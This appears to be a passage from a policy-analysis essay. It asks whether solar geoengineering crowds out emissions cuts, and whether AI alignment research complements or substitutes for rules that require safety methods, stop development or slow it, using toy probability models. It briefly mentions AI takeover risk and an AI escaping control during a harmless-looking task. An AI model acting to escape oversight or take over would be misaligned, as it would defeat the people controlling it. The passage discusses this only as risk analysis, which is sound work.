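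This is a reason to be careful with the reassuring surveys, whose texts usually describe a technology that is untested and frightening, as solar geoengineering is now. Fabre and Wagner reach a similar conclusion from a theoretical model of climate negotiations. While countries are unsure whether geoengineering would be catastrophic, those that fear it may agree to deep cuts so that nobody resorts to it. Research that settles the question removes this pressure to cut. If geoengineering turns out to be safe, countries use it instead of cutting, and if it turns out to be catastrophic, they stop expecting anyone to use it. Fabre and Wagner present this as an argument against the research.

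### Governments and fossil fuel companies

None of these experiments observed a real government or company. Politicians who cut emissions spend money and lose votes now, while much of the benefit comes after they leave office. They therefore have more to gain from an excuse for delay than a person deciding whether to spend a few euros on offsets. Someone who plays the policymaker in a game has no donors or industries to please. Merk and her coauthors acknowledge that their results don't resolve the worry about policymakers and interest groups.

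A fossil fuel company gains from delaying emissions cuts whether or not solar geoengineering works. It only needs to persuade enough legislators who would like a reason to vote against a carbon tax, even if the average voter is unconvinced. Wagner and Merk think vested interests "will surely exploit" the technology in this way. Low (2026), in *The changing shape of climate technofixes*, finds that many of the actors making climate change worse also promote speculative technologies as an answer to it.

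The historical record doesn't show whether the prospect of solar geoengineering weakens emissions cuts. SRM360 reports that few people have so far openly argued for delaying cuts because solar geoengineering is cheaper, and finds no clear sign that governments have cut less because of it. But opponents of strict climate policy have promoted adaptation, such as flood barriers, and carbon removal as alternatives to cuts. In the 1990s people worried that even talking about adaptation would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Adaptation later became a normal part of climate policy, and nobody knows how much faster emissions would have been cut without it.

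Crowding out could also happen without lobbying. SRM360 notes that economic models play a key role in climate policy discussions. These models recommend smaller emissions cuts when cheap solar geoengineering is available, and a finance ministry could adopt those cuts without the safeguards that the models assume an ideal planner would have.

The experiments also measure how people react within minutes of reading a short text. A working program would change the weather, the news and the positions of political parties for decades. Antoan and his coauthors warn that its effects on public opinion could be completely different from those in the experiments.

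### Whether governments that cut too little would cut even less

*Research on Solar Climate Intervention* (Bodansky and Parker, 2021) defended a small outdoor experiment that Harvard researchers had planned in Sweden. Opponents feared that even harmless field research would distract the public and politicians from cutting emissions. The article drew replies from Aldy and from Duncan McLaren, who studies the politics of geoengineering.

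Aldy disputes the argument, drawn from models, that decision-makers will make fewer emissions cuts because solar geoengineering lowers the value of each one. The argument assumes that they were choosing the best level of cuts in the first place, but the poor record of climate policy suggests they weren't. If a government ignored the value of cuts when it was high, it may not make fewer cuts when that value falls.

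The objection succeeds against that argument, but a government can scale back its emissions cuts without calculating the optimal level. It may be cutting just enough to satisfy voters and allies, and solar geoengineering could make them satisfied with less. In that case, Aldy's premise makes crowding out more worrying, because when cuts are already too small, each one a government abandons would have prevented more harm than it cost.

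Aldy also thinks solar geoengineering could lead to more cuts. He and his colleague Richard Zeckhauser call it an "awful action alert", because news that experts are considering blocking sunlight may convince people that the situation is serious. *Green Moral Hazards* calls this effect an "inverse moral hazard" and urges opponents of the technology to use it to draw attention to climate change. When Aldy wrote, the German and American experiments seemed to support the idea. Later experiments support only part of it, since people become more worried about the consequences of delay but don't clearly want more cuts.

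McLaren replies to Bodansky and Parker that they concentrate on individuals and neglect political effects. He also distinguishes between two experiments they cite. In the German one, people supported stronger emissions cuts. In the American one, some people became more concerned about climate change after hearing of a response that would not restrict their own emissions. McLaren thinks the American result illustrates moral hazard. He is right that concern isn't the same as willingness to cut emissions, but the result doesn't show that anyone became less willing.

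McLaren wants countries to agree on binding international rules for research first, rather than ban it or leave it unrestricted. The rules would include a duty to consult the public. The Harvard researchers had not consulted the local Saami people before preparing their experiment. He also doubts that small experiments would teach us enough to justify the political risk, because only use on a global scale could show how the whole climate responds.

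### Making geoengineering conditional on cuts

If governments might use solar geoengineering as an excuse to neglect emissions cuts, they could agree to make geoengineering depend on those cuts. In *Linking solar geoengineering and emissions reductions*, Reynolds (2022) considers attaching such conditions to research, to the decision to deploy and to how countries deploy it. In the version he finds most promising, one or more countries would claim the right to use solar geoengineering only if they met their own emissions goals and the rest of the world cut too little, and would promise not to use it otherwise.

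A country that wanted to use solar geoengineering would then have to cut its own emissions first. Countries that feared it could take away the right to use it by cutting their own emissions enough. The condition would reward emissions cuts that the prospect of geoengineering might otherwise discourage, much as a lower insurance premium rewards owners who install locks.

The threat works only on countries that dislike the prospect of solar geoengineering. A country that would welcome the cooling, but would rather let others run the program, could help trigger it by cutting emissions too little. Reynolds acknowledges that his proposal could be counterproductive and has problems of legitimacy and credibility. A government facing deadly heat seems unlikely to give up solar geoengineering because it narrowly missed a target, or to set a demanding target in the first place. Sconfienza (2021), in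 *Talking past each other on moral hazard in solar radiation management research*, sees a further collective problem if a country that has done its share can cool the whole atmosphere, because countries that have done nothing would benefit too.

### How much crowding out the world could afford

Nobody can yet measure how governments would respond, so it helps to know how large a response would make solar geoengineering harmful. In the toy warming example without the tipping loss, m units of emissions cuts and g units of solar geoengineering leave harm of (3 − m − g)² from heat and 3 − m from acidification.

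A world with one unit of cuts and no solar geoengineering has 2 degrees of warming and total harm of 4 + 2 = 6. Adding one unit of solar geoengineering lowers the harm to 1 + 2 = 3 if cuts stay the same. If cuts instead fall by d units, warming is 1 + d and the harm from acidification is 2 + d. The total is

(1 + d)² + (2 + d) = d² + 3d + 3.

Harm returns to 6 when d is about 0.79. Solar geoengineering therefore leaves the world better off unless it leads people to abandon more than about 79 percent of their cuts. But if cuts fell by half, harm would be 4.75, and more than half the benefit would be lost.

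Without acidification, the limit would be a full unit, because cuts and cooling would have the same effect. Acidification, which solar geoengineering doesn't solve, reduces the amount of crowding out we can accept, but it doesn't affect whether the two policies are substitutes. If acidification did five times as much harm, the limit would be only about 0.41. For a small program, the limit per degree of cooling is h′/(h′ + a), where h′ is the extra heat harm per degree of warming and a is the acidification harm per unit of lost cuts. At 2 degrees of warming in the original example, this is 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent.

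The calculation leaves out the money people save by cutting emissions less, which would raise the limit, and the cost and side effects of the cooling, which would lower it. If the cost and side effects amounted to a harm of 1, the limit would fall from 0.79 to 0.56.

A more serious omission is that people may cut emissions less because they expect cooling that never arrives or doesn't last. Suppose the program works as planned with some probability, and otherwise the world warms as much as it would have without the program.

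| Chance that the cooling works | Largest affordable fall in cuts | The same without acidification |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.08 |

In this example, reliability affects the limit far more than acidification does. The figures also assume that the cooling causes no extra harm if it fails. If we include the extra harm from sudden rewarming that we used earlier, a program with a 50% chance of failure does more harm than good, even if nobody scales back their emissions cuts.

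The small changes in most of the experiments would be well within the limit for a dependable program. For a technology with a one in ten chance of working, the limit would be a fall of just 6 percent. This comparison is rough because support for a carbon tax isn't the same as tons of carbon, and the harms in the example are invented.

#### The argument that crowding out is never that bad

kbog doesn't calculate a limit but is highly confident that crowding out will stay below it. The argument is that every partial environmental policy may weaken the pressure for others. If the effect were usually pernicious, decades of environmental policy would have increased pollution, and they plainly haven't. kbog concludes that we should forget about the worry.

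This is a good reply to people who raise the worry only against technologies they dislike. But the success of environmental policy as a whole doesn't show that every policy in it helped. Solar geoengineering also differs from most of the others because it doesn't cut emissions itself, so crowding out any other cuts increases emissions. A wind farm does cut emissions, so it increases pollution only if it crowds out more than one ton of other cuts for each ton it saves. In the toy example, the limit for solar geoengineering is 0.79 and falls as acidification becomes more harmful, while the limit for a wind farm stays at one unit.

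kbog also assumes that solar geoengineering offsets a fixed amount of emissions, so that one more point of cuts still removes a full point of the remaining emissions. The toy example makes a similar assumption about temperature. A commenter on the post asked whether the technology might instead weaken the effect of every ton, and kbog admitted to being unsure. If operators instead held the temperature to a chosen path, as in the model by Estrada and his coauthors, governments would have a much stronger reason to stop cutting.

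Another commenter pointed out that solar geoengineering is unusually cheap and quick, so a politician can propose putting off expensive investments now and using geoengineering in ten years if things go badly. Few other climate policies offer this excuse. It weakens emissions cuts before anyone knows whether the cooling will work, which is when the smallest loss of those cuts can be tolerated.

*The case for delaying solar geoengineering research*, another forum post, cites this worry as a reason to hold research back. The commenter doubted that research budgets make much difference, because people can already use the idea as an excuse not to cut emissions, whether the world spends $5 million or $20 million a year on research. If the idea would weaken emissions cuts anyway, that is no argument against research, but successful research could make the excuse more convincing. Players in the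 2026 game cut emissions less when the technology became more effective and certain.

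## Alignment research with rules that require safety methods and rules that stop development

People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether the world needs alignment research, regulation or both. Three positions from 2023 cover much of the disagreement, and each depends on how complete its author expects the two policies to be.

Barten's *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* starts from the claim that we are safe only if nobody ever builds a powerful unaligned AI. Aligning one system doesn't ensure this unless that system stops everyone else from building an unaligned one, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called a "pivotal act". (His toy example was melting all the world's graphics chips, which AI runs on.) Barten saw no sign that the leading companies planned such an act, so governments would have to restrict access to advanced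 AI even if researchers solved alignment. A government able to keep advanced AI from almost everyone could also ban it entirely, which would remove the risk without alignment research. Barten uses "regulation" to mean only measures that can limit someone's access to advanced AI, so a law like SB 53 wouldn't count.

The other two positions come from a discussion on the forum LessWrong. *Architects of Our Own Demise* (Roko, 2023) called for a stop to AI development and argued that survival takes both technical success and a stable society that still serves humans. Roko later reported a significant change of mind. A commenter, Max H, asked whether we need both, since either a technical solution or competent global governance "would mostly suffice". Max H argued that governments that could coordinate that well could indefinitely prevent anyone from building the technology. If researchers instead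 had a complete technical solution, Max H would mostly trust them to aim the AI at something good.

Nathan Helm-Burger replied that we should expect neither governance nor alignment to be close to perfect. He predicted poorly organized international governance and AI aligned just well enough to hold off disaster for a while. Max H clarified that in practice we should pursue both as vigorously as possible. Helm-Burger acknowledged that they disagreed less than he had thought, but he still doubted that partial success with one could make up for failure with the other.

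Max H was describing perfect policies and Helm-Burger imperfect ones, so both could be right. But two imperfect policies can still be substitutes, if either would be enough. They are complements if we need both, so Helm-Burger also has to assume that partial success in one field doesn't make up for failure in the other.

### What "solving" alignment would mean

The word "solve" causes some of the confusion. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates several meanings in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). In Carlsmith's own sense, someone has solved the problem once they have built superintelligent AI agents and can safely get the main benefits of their abilities, without AIs having escaped human control. Other people have more demanding standards in mind:

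| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Near-term safety | Humans keep control for roughly the first few decades after superintelligence |
| Safety at all scales | Developers can safely build even the most powerful AI possible |
| Fully competitive safety | They can do so while keeping up with extremely careless rivals |
| Permanent safety | Humans never lose control |
| Complete alignment | AIs fully share the values we would hold after ideal reflection |

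A solution in Carlsmith's sense guarantees none of these. A rogue AI might already be loose, the developer with the solution might be too weak compared with careless developers, or the safe methods might be too slow for a race. So Barten is right that it isn't enough. Max H's "complete technical solution" seems closer to the stronger standards.

Yet Carlsmith thinks the weaker goal is well worth pursuing, because it would give people safe superintelligent help with the remaining problems, including careless developers and poor coordination between governments. Carlsmith and Barten agree that solving alignment isn't enough, but they disagree about whether it would reduce the risk.

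### From "not enough" to "no use"

According to Barten's summary, aligning an AI without a pivotal act "would not reduce existential risk". Riley Harris objected that an aligned AI could help detect and prevent dangerous ones.

Barten answered that an aligned AI could help by preventing people from creating unaligned AIs or by keeping existing ones from causing extinction. Barten considered the first a form of regulation that a state would enforce with AI's help, and granted that it "may reduce existential risk somewhat". But Barten thought it more important to get regulation in place at all than to develop a far-fetched way of enforcing it better. Keeping existing unaligned AIs from causing extinction would work only if defense is easier than attack, which Barten doubted.

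Someone who answers this way gives up the claim that alignment would not reduce the risk. They also credit regulation with a benefit that wouldn't exist without alignment research. The research removes the same amount of risk whatever we call the benefit.

A formula shows what the original claim would need. Let z be the chance that regulation stops dangerous AI everywhere, and s the chance that the leading AI is aligned. Let u be the chance that an aligned AI, without such regulation, can protect the world from careless developers. The chance of a safe outcome is then

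z + (1 − z)su.

If z is 0.2, research that raises s from 0.4 to 0.7 adds 12 percentage points of safety when u is 0.5, and 2.4 points when u is 0.1. The research adds nothing only if u is zero. Barten doesn't seem to believe that u is zero, because the same post says that bets on any of the possible solutions could be worthwhile.

Nobody can measure u, and people who have thought about it disagree widely. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Barten's post argued that aligned AIs could gain such a lead in industry and resources, partly in space, that no later AI could catch up. The commenter also argued that aligned AIs could block engineered diseases with physical barriers and sterilization, and find software flaws before attackers did. Barten replied that most people would want to rein in an AI growing that powerful, even if its makers called it aligned, and that an AI might be able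 to take over the world before any AI could build an industrial base in space. Another commenter thought that defense takes more intelligence than attack.

Barten's priorities could still be right if u is small. With u at 0.1 and s at 0.4, raising z by 0.05 adds 4.8 points, twice as much as the research adds. But this argument depends on how much each policy costs and achieves, which would have to be estimated.

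### Rules that require safety methods

Whether alignment research and regulation are substitutes or complements depends on what a rule does. Some rules make developers more likely to use the best available safety methods. Let q be the chance that developers use these methods, and s the chance that the methods work. If a safe outcome requires both, its chance is roughly q × s.

| | Methods work with chance 0.4 | Methods work with chance 0.7 | Research adds |
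|---|---|---|---|
| Developers use them with chance 0.5 | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Developers use them with chance 0.8 | 32% | 56% | 24 points |

Alignment research and rules that require safety methods are complements, because a method reduces risk only if developers use it. The benefit of the rules also depends on the research. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 12 points before the research and 21 points after it, and it would add nothing if no method worked.

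How much a rule adds to the value of research depends on how much it changes what developers do. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that most leading developers already publish safety frameworks, so a law that requires them to do so achieves little. The post also raises the concern that such a law could lead companies to publish toothless frameworks that they can easily follow. If a mild rule raised q only from 0.50 to 0.52, the research in the table would add 15.6 points instead of 15. The rule and the research would still be complements, but a funder could reasonably ignore the interaction.

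A badly designed rule could make safety methods worse. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells a fictional story about Alice, a safety researcher who worries that her company hasn't fully explored what its new model can do. Her manager tells her to improve the model's poor face recognition instead, so that the model can get past a regulator. The story shows how a rule could do harm, but not how often it would. If a rule raised q from 0.5 to 0.8 but diverted so much effort that s fell from 0.4 to 0.25, the chance of a safe outcome would stay at 20 percent. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats regulation as a minimum investment in safety and argues that a weak minimum can backfire.

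The formula also assumes that developers who don't use the best methods are certain to cause a catastrophe. More realistically, they have some lower chance b of a safe outcome, so the total is qs + (1 − q)b. Research can raise b too, for instance by improving the cheap methods that every company uses. If it raises b from 0.1 to 0.2 and s from 0.4 to 0.7, it adds 20 points when q is 0.5 and 26 when q is 0.8, so the interaction shrinks from 9 points to 6. The interaction would disappear if research raised b as much as s.

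### The alignment tax

Developers may neglect good safety methods because they are too burdensome. AI researchers call the extra burden of building an aligned system, compared with an unaligned one, the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* explains that it can take the form of extra time, extra computing power or worse performance, as well as money. With no tax, developers would have no reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the highest possible tax, alignment would remove all of a system's performance, and developers could choose only between an unaligned AI and none.

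Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano distinguishes between making developers willing to bear the tax and reducing it through research. The overview of the talk in *AI Alignment Landscape* places policy work in the first category. A rule that requires safety methods is one way to make developers bear the tax.

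Research can therefore change a safety method in two ways, which have opposite effects on the value of a rule requiring it. Suppose a method works 60 percent of the time but is expensive, so developers have a 30 percent chance of using it without a rule and a 90 percent chance with one.

| | Use without the rule | Use with the rule | The rule adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive method that works 60% of the time | 30% | 90% | 36 points |
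| Research makes it work 90% of the time | 30% | 90% | 54 points |
| Research makes it cheap instead | 70% | 95% | 15 points |

Alignment research complements a rule requiring a safety method if it makes the method work better, but substitutes for the rule if it makes the method cheaper, because most developers would then use it without being required to. A foundation that knows only that a grant is for "alignment research" can't tell which effect to expect.

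Making a safety method cheaper makes a rule requiring it less necessary if companies could already afford the method, but it can complement the rule if the original cost was so high that companies would evade the rule or leave the country. Suppose nobody would use the method without a rule and only 10 percent would with one, so the rule adds 6 points. Research that lowers the cost to the level in the table's first row raises the rule's effect to 36 points.

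#### How large the tax might be

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) calculates the part of the alignment tax that consists of lost performance. Young represents safety as a direction in the space that an AI uses to encode information, and capabilities as a set of directions in the same space. The tax rate is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the safety direction and that set, so it is zero at 90 degrees, 25 percent at 60 degrees and 100 percent at zero degrees. The formula assumes that AIs represent properties like these as straight lines, and it doesn't cover extra time or computing power.

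The tax may also change as AI becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) contrasts problems with a lasting solution, such as using error-correcting codes to send clear signals, with problems that need constant work, such as computer security. Most problems probably combine the two, with the tax highest while researchers are still learning how to make the technology safe. Cotton-Barratt expects the peak for AI when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Coordination should be fairly easy if safety never needs more than 0.1 percent of what developers spend on capabilities, but the world would need very serious coordination if safety needed a thousand times as much as capabilities. The same research to lower the tax could therefore complement a rule near the peak and substitute for it later.

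*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* argues, more hopefully, that perhaps fewer than 1 percent of an AI's tasks could lead to a catastrophe. A company that pays a large safety tax on every task will lose business to one that doesn't. If it instead used a system ten times as expensive for only 1 percent of its tasks, and all tasks otherwise cost the same, its total costs would rise by only 9 percent. This works only if the company can tell beforehand which tasks are dangerous, and an AI trying to escape control might do so during a task that looked harmless.

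### Rules that stop development

Now suppose that a rule stops everyone from building dangerous AI with chance z, and that developers otherwise build it and make it safe with chance s. The chance of a safe outcome is

z + (1 − z)s.

This is the earlier formula for Barten's argument with u set to 1, so it leaves aside careless rivals. Raising s from 0.4 to 0.7 adds 24 points when z is 0.2, but only 15 when z is 0.5. Similarly, raising z from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 18 points before the research and 9 after it. The policies are substitutes, like the town's two flood pumps, because research makes no difference to safety if nobody builds the AI. Max H's remark describes the extreme cases, where one chance reaches 1 and the other policy adds nothing.

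An unlikely ban barely affects the value of research. If the chance of a ban, z, is 0.02, the research keeps 98 percent of the value it would have without the ban. That chance can change over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines which events and advances in AI could make it harder for governments to restrain development later. If governments lose that ability, alignment research will matter more.

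Barten's argument also covers a rule that would stop everyone except a handful of developers whom governments consider safe. Those developers would still build powerful AI, so somebody would still have to align it. Let p be the chance that such a rule works, and keep u for the chance that an aligned AI can protect the world without it. The chance of a safe outcome is then s(p + (1 − p)u). With u at 0.1, raising s from 0.4 to 0.7 adds 8.4 percentage points when p is 0.2 and 16.5 when p is 0.5. Alignment research adds more when the rule is more likely to work, so the two are complements, even though the rule stops nearly every developer. Barten treats going from stopping almost everyone to stopping everyone as a small step for enforcement, but that step reverses the rule's effect on the value of alignment research.

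A bill that combines several clauses can complement alignment research or substitute for it. Suppose a bill raises q from 0.5 to 0.8 through safety standards and also creates a chance z of a complete ban, so that the chance of a safe outcome is z + (1 − z)qs. Research adds 15 points to that chance without the bill. With the bill, it adds 19.2 points if z is 0.2 and 12 points if z is 0.5. The bill as a whole complements research if z is below 0.375. The two clauses are substitutes for each other, because safety standards don't matter if the ban succeeds. Determining how the Sanders and Casar bill or the SAFE AI Act relates to alignment research would require the same calculation with much less certain numbers.

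### What the formulas leave out

#### The value of a world without advanced AI

The formula for a ban counts a world without advanced AI as a full success. Carlsmith calls this outcome a "costly non-failure", because people keep control but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence.

A ban could also require dangerous enforcement powers. One commenter on Barten's post argued that a state strong enough to permanently prevent unauthorized AI would be more stable than any state in history and might lock in a society that most democracies would find unacceptable. Barten, however, expected people to keep their democracies and freedom of expression. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith supports restraint in principle but accepts that it could concentrate power, give up a competitive advantage and leave the world exposed to other dangers for longer.

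To include these costs, suppose a good future with advanced AI is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a world where development has stopped is worth v. The expected value is then zv + (1 − z)s. Research still adds 1 − z for each unit of s, so v does not affect whether the two policies are substitutes. But it does affect whether the ban is worth having, because raising z helps only when v is greater than s. Progress in alignment could therefore make a beneficial ban harmful. If v is 0.6, for example, raising z from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.06 to the expected value when s is 0.4 but subtracts 0.03 when s is 0.7.

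The author of *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* wants an international ban on superintelligence that lasts only until someone can prove it safe. Research keeps more of its value under such a ban, because it could allow governments to lift it. Suppose research succeeds with the same chance s during the ban, and that the world then gets the full benefits. With v at 0.6, raising s from 0.4 to 0.7 adds 26.4 points of value when z is 0.2 and 21 when z is 0.5. Under a permanent ban, the figures would be 24 and 15. The policies are still substitutes, but much weaker ones. (A temporary slowdown, which also buys time for research, needs a model with dates in it.)

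#### Who controls an aligned AI

The letter s stands for success at making an AI do what its developers intend, so alignment research can succeed completely even if people use AI to do harm. For example, Carlsmith does not count it as a loss of control if a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world, or if a dictator orders an AI general to invade a neighboring country.

Max H mostly trusted leading researchers not to abuse their position, and thought that few would choose something as ridiculous as making their chief executive a god-emperor. Another commenter called it "quite the gamble" to rely on someone turning down nearly unlimited power. Roko thought that even honest and controllable AIs could displace people, like an invasive species, without anyone intending harm, if competing companies and armies had to rely on them.

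We can add m, the chance that neither misuse of aligned AI nor competition causes a catastrophe. The ban formula becomes z + (1 − z)sm. If m is 0.5, the research adds half as much as before, 12 points when z is 0.2 and 7.5 when z is 0.5. The ban becomes more valuable, because it also prevents misuse by stopping the AI from being built. Policies that raise m, such as limits on what one company or official can order an AI to do, are complements to alignment research, since a good outcome requires both.

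Research could also lower m by making AI more obedient to whoever controls it. Without a ban, research that raised s from 0.4 to 0.7 but lowered m from 0.8 to 0.45 would slightly reduce the chance of a good outcome, from 32 to 31.5 percent. Such a large side effect seems unlikely, but even a smaller one would cancel part of the benefit.

### Why pessimists and optimists should disagree

Carlsmith suggests that three "security factors" determine whether a civilization handles AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the danger. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it can build safely. The goal is to keep the frontier within the range.

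Safety progress raises the safety range and restraint holds down the frontier, so both narrow the gap between them. For example, if we could count capability in levels, alignment research might raise the safety range by two levels, and a limit on how powerful AI may be might lower the frontier by two.

| | Frontier | Safety range | Research alone | Rule alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's view | 5 | 3 | safe | safe | safe |
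| Pessimist's view | 7 | 3 | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

The two policies are substitutes for an optimist and complements for a pessimist. Uncertainty about the size of the gap smooths these results into the logistic curve described earlier. News of a large grant for alignment research should therefore make an optimist less keen to campaign for the rule and a pessimist more keen. A pessimist would need a further reason to give up on either policy, such as a gap so large that both together would almost certainly fail.

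This applies to rules that limit capabilities by degrees. If a rule either stops all development or fails, the policies are substitutes under the formula z + (1 − z)s for both optimists and pessimists, who will disagree only about how much each policy is worth. Both groups should also see research that improves safety methods as a complement to a rule requiring developers to use them.

#### Knowing when to stop

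Restraint helps little if people can't tell when it is needed. Suppose a dangerous AI will soon appear unless alignment research succeeds, which has chance s. If it fails, testers recognize the danger with chance e, and governments or companies then stop in time with chance r. The chance of a safe outcome is s + (1 − s)er. If s is 0.4, raising e from 0.5 to 1 adds 6 percentage points to that chance when r is 0.2 and 24 when r is 0.8. Risk evaluation and restraint are therefore complements, and both are substitutes for alignment research.

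Some alignment researchers evaluate risk, for example by looking inside a model for signs of deception. Their work complements a rule that can stop development, whereas work on training safer models competes with it. A commenter on Barten's post argued that research showing that the risk is high may be the most powerful tool for winning strict regulation, because doubt about the danger is the biggest obstacle. Barten replied that the public readily believes AI could be misaligned and mostly doubts that it will soon be powerful enough to take over. If Barten is right, demonstrations of what AI can do may persuade more people than demonstrations of misalignment.

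Better evaluation can even keep a ban and research on safer training from reducing each other's value. Carlsmith distinguishes the difficulty of the problem, which nobody controls, from how well a civilization responds to it. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or too hard to solve in time, and that research raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 percent in the easy case. The research then adds 20 percentage points on average. If a ban is 50 percent likely in either case, the research adds only 10 points. But if good tests lead governments to ban advanced AI only in the hard case, the research still adds the full 20 points, because the ban never stops an AI that the research would have made safe.

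## Alignment research with rules that slow development

When a rule only slows AI development, somebody still eventually builds advanced AI. The delay makes that AI safer only if people use the extra time well. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the question about slowing AI was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people much. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

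This is a reason to think alignment research and slower development are complements. But productive research also reduces the risk quickly, which leaves less risk for further delay to prevent.

### A toy model of delay

An invented model, much simpler than the published ones below, shows when each effect is stronger. Let R₀ be the hazard of the AI that developers would build without any delay, meaning the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. During a delay of T months, researchers remove a constant fraction of the remaining hazard each month, so the hazard falls to R₀e^(−sT). Here s is safety productivity, or how much a month of research lowers later hazard. Further delay then reduces the hazard, per month, by

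s · R₀ · e^(−sT).

A higher s makes each month of research more effective but leaves less hazard to reduce after T months. The derivative of this expression with respect to s is R₀e^(−sT)(1 − sT), which is positive while sT is below 1 and negative after that. Research productivity and delay are therefore complements during the first 1/s months and substitutes later.

The table shows how much of the original hazard another month of delay removes. The middle column uses a productivity of 0.086, which comes from a model described below, and the others use half and double that.

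| Delay already in place | s = 0.043 | s = 0.086 | s = 0.172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| 6 months | 3.3% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| 12 months | 2.6% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| 24 months | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

At the start, doubling productivity doubles the value of a month of delay. After a year of delay, the first doubling still raises the value of another month, but the second lowers it. After two years, both doublings lower it. If s were zero, no amount of delay would help.

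A legislature deciding whether to adopt a one-year slowdown needs to know how much the whole year would reduce the hazard. The year removes 40 percent of the original hazard at the lowest research productivity in the table, 64 percent at the middle one and 87 percent at the highest. Evidence that alignment research is more productive can therefore strengthen the case for adopting a slowdown while weakening the case for extending it.

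Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei about how much a year or two would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably require international coordination.

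Part of this disagreement may be about s. Suppose an optimist puts s at 0.086 and a pessimist puts it at a quarter of that. The optimist expects the first year of delay to remove 64 percent of the original hazard and the third year to remove 8 percent, while the pessimist expects 23 and 14 percent. If they agree about R₀, the pessimist has less reason to start a slowdown but more reason to continue it into a third year. A pessimist who also thinks R₀ is much higher could have more reason to do both.

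### Four ways to slow development

The toy model assumes that safety research continues at the same pace during the delay, but that depends on the rule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose four options for the United States:

- **A temporary pause** on making the most advanced models more capable. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all of their computing power to serve customers.
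- **Minimum shares of computing power**, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research.
- **A lag on the AI used for AI research**, so that companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A cap on risk**, such as a 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

A pause that sends all computing power to customers gives safety researchers more time but leaves them none for experiments. Reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety research protects that research, but auditors may struggle to tell it from work that makes models more capable. Lifland and colleagues would therefore make companies publish most of the code and results produced with the reserved share. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

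A cap on risk rewards any measure that makes a company safer, including withdrawing a misaligned model or using a safer but more expensive design. Lifland and colleagues consider it the best option if assessors apply it well, but they warn that it may give companies too little reason to fund alignment research that would help only in the long run. A company can meet a monthly cap by holding back its models without learning how to make the next ones safe.

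Larsen and Dean illustrate their newer proposal with a company that cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share for other research, which includes safety, from 4 to 11 percent. A rule like this would increase alignment research and slow development, but the two could still be substitutes, with each reducing the added benefit of the other.

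### What a month of delay is worth

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) turns these proposals into an economic model. The model covers the "takeoff", the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and the first that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The main inputs come from Lifland and colleagues, who offered them "for the sake of example". Without regulation, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. A well-run cap on risk would reduce that chance to about 40 percent. These are one group's judgments about events that have never happened, and other estimates are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting team that put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of an extremely bad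 outcome.

At full speed, a company in the model devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, which makes models more powerful, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from running a model of a given capability, so it accumulates for as long as the company stays at that capability level. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, so it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Slowing down adds months of state hazard without changing the total step hazard.

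Safety researchers build up a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies both kinds of hazard by e^(−S). With the usual safety effort, S grows by about 0.086 a month, so each month of research lowers all later hazards by 8.3 percent.

A month's pause then saves approximately

m × A − w.

Here m is the knowledge that researchers gain in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of running the current model for another month. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of 1.386. At the start of the takeoff, most of the hazard is still ahead and running the current model adds little, so a month's pause reduces the total hazard by about 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117.

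In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual safety effort, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan chose the productivity of 0.086 to produce that result, so it isn't independent evidence that a pause would work so well. Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause represents the cap on risk that Lifland and colleagues had in mind.

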